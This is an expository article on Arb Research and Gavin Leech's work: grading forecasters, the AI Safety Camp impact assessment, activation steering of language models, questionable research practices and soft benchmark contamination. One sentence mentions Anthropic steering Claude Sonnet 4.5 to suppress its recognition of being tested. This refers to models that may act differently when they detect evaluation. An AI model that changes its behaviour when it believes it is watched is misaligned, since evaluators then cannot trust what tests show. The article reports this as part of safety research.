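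The objection is fair, since Luu's own scores depend on how strictly he grades. He gives Yegge 50% for nine predictions read as written, but between 78% and 89% if he counts those that were right in general direction. Some of the gap between Luu's futurists and Arb's writers could therefore come from stricter grading. The rest may come from the choice of people, since professional futurists have a reason to make bold claims. Luu thanks Leech and Yagudin for their comments on his post, but neither seems to have published a reply.

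### The AI Safety Camp assessment

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams to work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb $10,000 to assess it, and Holton and Yagudin (2024) reported the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. They focused on how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp, and did not judge the quality of anyone's research.

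Holton and Yagudin tracked the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before, excluding work from their camp projects. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin judged that eight had plausibly changed career because of the camp. They also surveyed participants from every camp. About 10% (24 people) responded, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal.

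Holton settled on a conversion rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. He assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. This gives anything from $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, although the summary reports only the middle of the range, $12,000 to $30,000. Applying the same assumptions to each of the underlying estimates gives a still wider spread:

| Estimate | Conversion rate | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
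|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 new authors | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Survey answers taken at face value | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| The eight plausible career changes | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Survey, assuming the camp converted no one who didn't reply | 1.6% | $37,400 | $186,800 |

Nobody knows what the participants would have done without the camp, which attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. A participant with no research experience may have been about to enter the field anyway, and the camp may have redirected one who already had experience. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, but Leech recalls that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants, which would leave few people to compare. Holton and Yagudin had no such group and instead compared the camp's cost with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which spent about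 $53,000 a year on each person learning to do safety research. They acknowledge that the grants may support people at a later stage.

Arb declared a conflict of interest because both Leech and Yagudin had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but Leech, Yagudin and the organisers could comment on the draft. Only four or five respondents found the camp pivotal, and the report names Leech as typical of them. His answer doesn't affect the 7.9% estimate, which covers only later camps.

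Ryan Kidd of MATS, a more selective research fellowship, objected to the focus on new researchers. He thinks MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, and that the scarcest resource is mentorship, not money. Some people attend both programmes, so each could claim credit for the same researcher. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, agreed that the programmes do different jobs but rejected the idea of a pipeline with fixed stages. Her reason was that someone who had led a project the year before was now a participant in another.

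The estimates of the camp's value were sensitive to their assumptions. Holton calculated in the comments that the camp produced 333 quality-adjusted years of research per $1 million. Joel Becker replied that the framework Holton had borrowed gives much less weight to engineers and to work done in later years. Holton cut the figure to about 75 and said that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that.

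The camp's funding remained uncertain after the assessment. Under the post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one commenter said the assessment consisted mostly of asking alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now, but noted that many had really liked the camp and that alumni seemed to make up a significant part of the field. A private donor who had given €5,000 said it seemed insane that the camp wasn't getting funded, citing his own excellent experience there.

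Linsefors said that a second Arb report would ask people who had attended several programmes how much each had helped. This could divide the credit between programmes better, but it would still rely on people's guesses about how their careers would have gone otherwise. MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni has the same problem, and MATS cautions that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful and that their views of its effect are subjective.

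## Steering language models and measuring their progress

Leech's technical work on language models faces the same problem as Arb's scoring of forecasters, because whether a method works, or how much a model has improved, depends on the comparison. His best-known work in this area is on Activation Addition (ActAdd), a method of changing a model's output without retraining it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. Alexander Turner led the project. Leech formalised the algorithm, designed some of the experiments and wrote the main text from an earlier post. Juan Vazquez of Arb ran many of the later tests.

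### How Activation Addition works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. ActAdd relies on the idea that some directions in the space of activations correspond to concepts such as love or anger, so that shifting the activations in one of those directions shifts the output.

The user starts with two short prompts that differ in the relevant property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The model runs on each, and the user records the activations at one chosen layer. Subtracting the second set from the first removes much of what the prompts have in common and leaves a "steering vector". The user multiplies this vector by a number that sets its strength. When the model reads a new prompt, the user adds the result to the activations at the same layer, near the start of the text, and the remaining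 layers run as usual. As a formula:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the list of activations for the new prompt, h₊ is the list for the prompt with the wanted property, h₋ is the list for its opposite, c is the strength, and h′ is the list passed to the next stage of the model. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with h = (1, 4), h₊ = (3, 2) and h₋ = (1, 3). Then h₊ − h₋ = (2, −1). Multiplying by c = 2 gives (4, −2), and adding that to h gives h′ = (5, 2). In GPT-2-XL, the small 2019 model the team used for many of its tests, each list has 1,600 numbers.

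GPT-2-XL normally continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult. It continued them with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when given the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. But the method is fiddly. A "Love" vector without "Hate" subtracted from it had no useful effect, and a wedding vector at strength 100 produced near-gibberish. The user also needs access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't offer to customers.

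### What the original tests found

The team's running example was a vector that made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings. When the team applied it at the best layer, over 90% of the model's outputs contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. To check for side effects, the team gave the steered model nearly 30,000 factual sentences to complete, and its accuracy hardly changed. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one vector and one kind of knowledge, and the team did not test whether steering harms reasoning.

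The team then tried ActAdd on two larger models from Meta, OPT and Llama 3. In the toxicity test, a model continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and an automated service scored its output. In the sentiment test, the model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment.

| Test | OPT, unsteered | OPT, prompted | OPT, ActAdd | Llama 3, unsteered | Llama 3, ActAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
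| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative reviews turned positive | 44.5% | 36.5% | 56.4% | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive reviews turned negative | 17.5% | 30.7% | 43.2% | 13.8% | 26.8% |

Turner and colleagues reported that their method, ActAdd, achieved the best results so far on reducing toxicity and on turning negative reviews positive. The second result depends on the choice of model. On OPT, a rival method called PREADD turned 62.4% of negative reviews positive, more than ActAdd did, though PREADD's text was much less fluent. ActAdd scored higher only with Llama 3, a newer model.

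The comparison with prompting is also weak. In two of the three tests, prompting OPT did worse than leaving it alone, which isn't surprising, since OPT wasn't trained to follow instructions. The team took the rival methods' figures from earlier papers, which had used different settings for choosing each next word. The team's own settings restricted the model to its most likely words, which makes text more predictable and probably explains part of ActAdd's large advantage in fluency.

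### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Later studies used models that do follow instructions, and prompting usually worked best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making two of Google's Gemma 2 models work 500 different concepts into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of the three is low. Prompting averaged 0.89, and the fine-tuning methods averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. "Difference-in-means", which is essentially ActAdd with averages over many examples instead of one pair of prompts, scored 0.24. A new steering method that learns its vector by training scored 0.54.

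Steering works better when the target is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared general aims, such as sounding enthusiastic, with exact ones, such as including the word "hooray". On the larger Gemma model, steering with difference-in-means did about as well as prompting on the general aims. On the exact ones, it scored close to 0 out of 4, while prompting scored about 3.

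Steering can also work on average but fail on individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that it often had the opposite of the intended effect. In the follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), about half the samples in the six hardest-to-steer datasets moved the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions across the training examples. This suggests that steering fails when a behaviour doesn't correspond to a single direction, because no single vector can capture it. Results also depend on the model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three related methods on up to 36 models, and many showed no improvement.

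Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* was unfair to steering with sparse autoencoders, the tools behind the sparse coding described earlier, and that this kind of steering comes close to one of the fine-tuning methods when the features are better chosen. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, vary the strength of the steering from word to word. On all three models they tried, their best version beat prompting at giving the model a particular trait, but it did not consistently beat prompting on other tasks.

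In the broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's. They measured each method's intended effect and its side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. They tested only two models, both from the Gemma 2 family, and their overall result weights every side effect equally.

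Turner reached a similar conclusion about a trained form of steering while working at Google DeepMind. Turner and Mark Kurzeja used it to raise Gemini 1.5's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. On an updated Gemini, prompting with 256 worked examples gave 95% accuracy while steering gave 92.6%, and they ended the project. They also found that an apparent improvement on a different test had come from labels that marked wrong answers as correct.

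For someone who just wants different output, a prompt is therefore usually the better first choice. Steering is still useful for research because it can change things inside a model that a prompt can't easily change. Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests in the experiment described earlier.

### Practices that flatter a result

Questionable research practices are choices that make a result look better than it is without amounting to fraud. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues wrote about them in *Questionable practices in machine learning* (2024). Research on steering has some good examples of these practices.

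Showing only the best outputs makes a method look more reliable than it is. If a method produces something impressive 30% of the time, the best of three attempts will be impressive 66% of the time. For each printed example, the ActAdd team generated three completions and chose the most compelling. They also dropped one of their 12 showcase vectors because its completions were unimpressive. They disclosed both choices and published all three completions for the vectors they kept, so readers can correct for the selection.

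Comparing a new method with a weak alternative can also make the method look better than it is. Researchers naturally spend more effort on their own method than on its rivals, and some of the difference in results comes from that extra effort. The alternative can also be weak by accident. Turner and Kurzeja's early success came partly from the first Gemini 1.5 being poor at learning from examples in its prompt, which they recognised only in hindsight.

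A third is contamination, which affects nearly every claim about AI progress. Developers try to prevent it by deleting training documents that share long strings of text with a test question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that this doesn't remove paraphrases, discussions of the question or synthetic variants. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that allows for differences in wording, and lists 36 cases that only this kind of search flagged as contaminated.

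### How reworded test questions raise scores

Leech proposed the research question for the most detailed of these studies, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), and helped design it. The study examined "semantic duplicates", training examples that share the logic of a test question but not its wording. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program, with different variable names, that does the same job. A model that learns from the training example can answer the test question, and a filter that looks for matching text won't catch the duplicate.

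The team searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They covered a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all of the data from the later stages. They used software to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model to judge which were true duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the harder programming problems in CodeForces. The filters that AI developers use would each have removed at most 6.5% of these duplicates.

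The team calls its figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. It is less clear that the CodeForces figure is a lower bound. The judge compared each problem with at least 100 candidates. If it wrongly accepted just 1% of them, and its errors were independent, 63% of problems would appear to have a duplicate by chance. In the team's manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, although a second model then rechecked the pairs it had accepted. A more cautious figure for CodeForces is 28%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the close matches sampled were duplicates.

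To measure the effect on scores, the team split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a related control benchmark. If the training had taught a general skill, the control score should have risen too. The ranges below cover different ways of rewording the questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After, reworded half | After, other half | Control, before and after |
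|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning) | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, then 67.0% |

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalisation" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Only MuSR clearly shows this. Rewording barely helped on ZebraLogic and sometimes hurt. The MBPP training also improved scores on the control, which looks like a more general gain in programming. The team acknowledges that the MuSR control may have been too hard to register a modest improvement, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. The model also learned from worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so part of the gain may come from imitating its reasoning.

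The team also tested a more realistic level of contamination. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. For Olmo 3 and two Qwen models from Alibaba, accuracy on the other half ended 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without the reworded questions. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the version trained without them got worse during training.

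The team based the amount of duplicates in the experiment on MBPP, whose exercises are elementary and common online. It found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched, so the experiment shows how that amount would affect MuSR scores, but not that any real model was trained on such duplicates. Duplicates of difficult benchmarks may be much rarer than those of MBPP. But companies now produce reworded training data on a large scale, so their private data may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's.

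The team recommends reporting a control benchmark beside each main one. This takes little effort and would help outsiders who can't inspect a company's training data.

### The case against rapid general progress in 2025

Leech had already used this argument in the December 2025 editorial, *AI in 2025*. He began with the three measures he distrusted least. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks and weights them by difficulty. ADeLe rates a model on 18 abilities. The HCAST time horizon estimates the length of the software tasks a model can handle, and had been doubling about every seven months. Together they suggested that progress in 2025 was as fast as in the whole preceding era of language models.

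Leech didn't think these numbers were enough, because developers are under so much pressure to do well on anything people measure. He suggested that apparent progress has four sources: real improvement in general ability, hidden contamination, training for particular benchmarks, and training for a small set of useful tasks. He thought it reasonable, "with low confidence", to give each 25%. He doesn't derive these shares from data, and the later experiments on duplicates don't provide them. A model trained to do a few useful tasks well is more useful, so the guess is less dismissive of progress than it may sound.

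Leech concluded that models were "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". He thought developers had mostly extended the training data to cover more kinds of task, and that the models were not generalising far beyond it. Training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, had not clearly improved performance on tasks without them. He also noted that 11% of the abilities that ADeLe measures were worse in OpenAI's o3 than in its predecessor. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, scores had risen from 4% to 12%. Models had begun to help with research mathematics, but Leech thought the results were new implications of known facts and techniques, and that people had nearly always guided the work.

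One commenter, a programmer, said the editorial dramatically understated how much coding had changed in a year. Another argued that a tool becomes useful only past a certain threshold, so steady improvement can suddenly make it worth using. Leech agreed, said he had already named coding as an exception, and promised a footnote.

The disagreement about generalisation was deeper. One commenter said that anyone who asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain a paper or propose follow-up experiments would see abilities that its initial training alone could not have produced. Leech replied that he was uncertain and wanted a testable version of the claim. He guessed that less than 10% of the improvement on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, but couldn't find a measure of this.

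Another commenter mentioned that Claude was getting better at Pokémon games, apparently without training on them. Leech said he assumed that developers train for any benchmark that gets a lot of attention, but that an explicit denial would change his mind. The commenter found one on the project's video stream, and Leech accepted it. This is weak evidence against his conclusion, since it concerns a single game.

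### How the argument looks after 2026

Models did far better in 2026 than a reader would have expected from the editorial's tone. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of the year, but he reports that it had reached 94% by September. That score may not cover the same questions as the 12% Leech cited for the hardest tier. One also can't tell from a score alone whether a model generalised or had practised on similar problems.

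OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence, because the problem was unsolved and the training data couldn't have contained a published solution. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to turn an approach into a complete proof, and the kind of contamination Spiesberger and colleagues studied can't explain that.

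The proof doesn't refute everything Leech said about mathematics, because he counted new implications of existing techniques as within the range of the training data and conceded that most mathematics probably fits that description. But this makes his claim so broad that hardly any proof could count against it, so it is little help in predicting what models will be unable to do.

Results on other kinds of work remain uneven. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such a profile "jagged",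 meaning that a model can match experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI's figures fit Leech's view that training improves some tasks much more than others, but they are weak evidence for it because some of these tasks may be harder. The doubling of the success rate in seven months is also hard to reconcile with the idea that usefulness is lagging.

Leech's doubts about measurement have held up better than his judgement of usefulness. In the 2026 paper on duplicates, he wrote that readers could easily mistake its results for a debunking of AI, and that benchmark gains are real but partly shallow. He also accepted that shallow generalisation may matter little in practice if developers can cover all common tasks in the training data. It would still matter for uncommon tasks, where a high benchmark score could give users false confidence.
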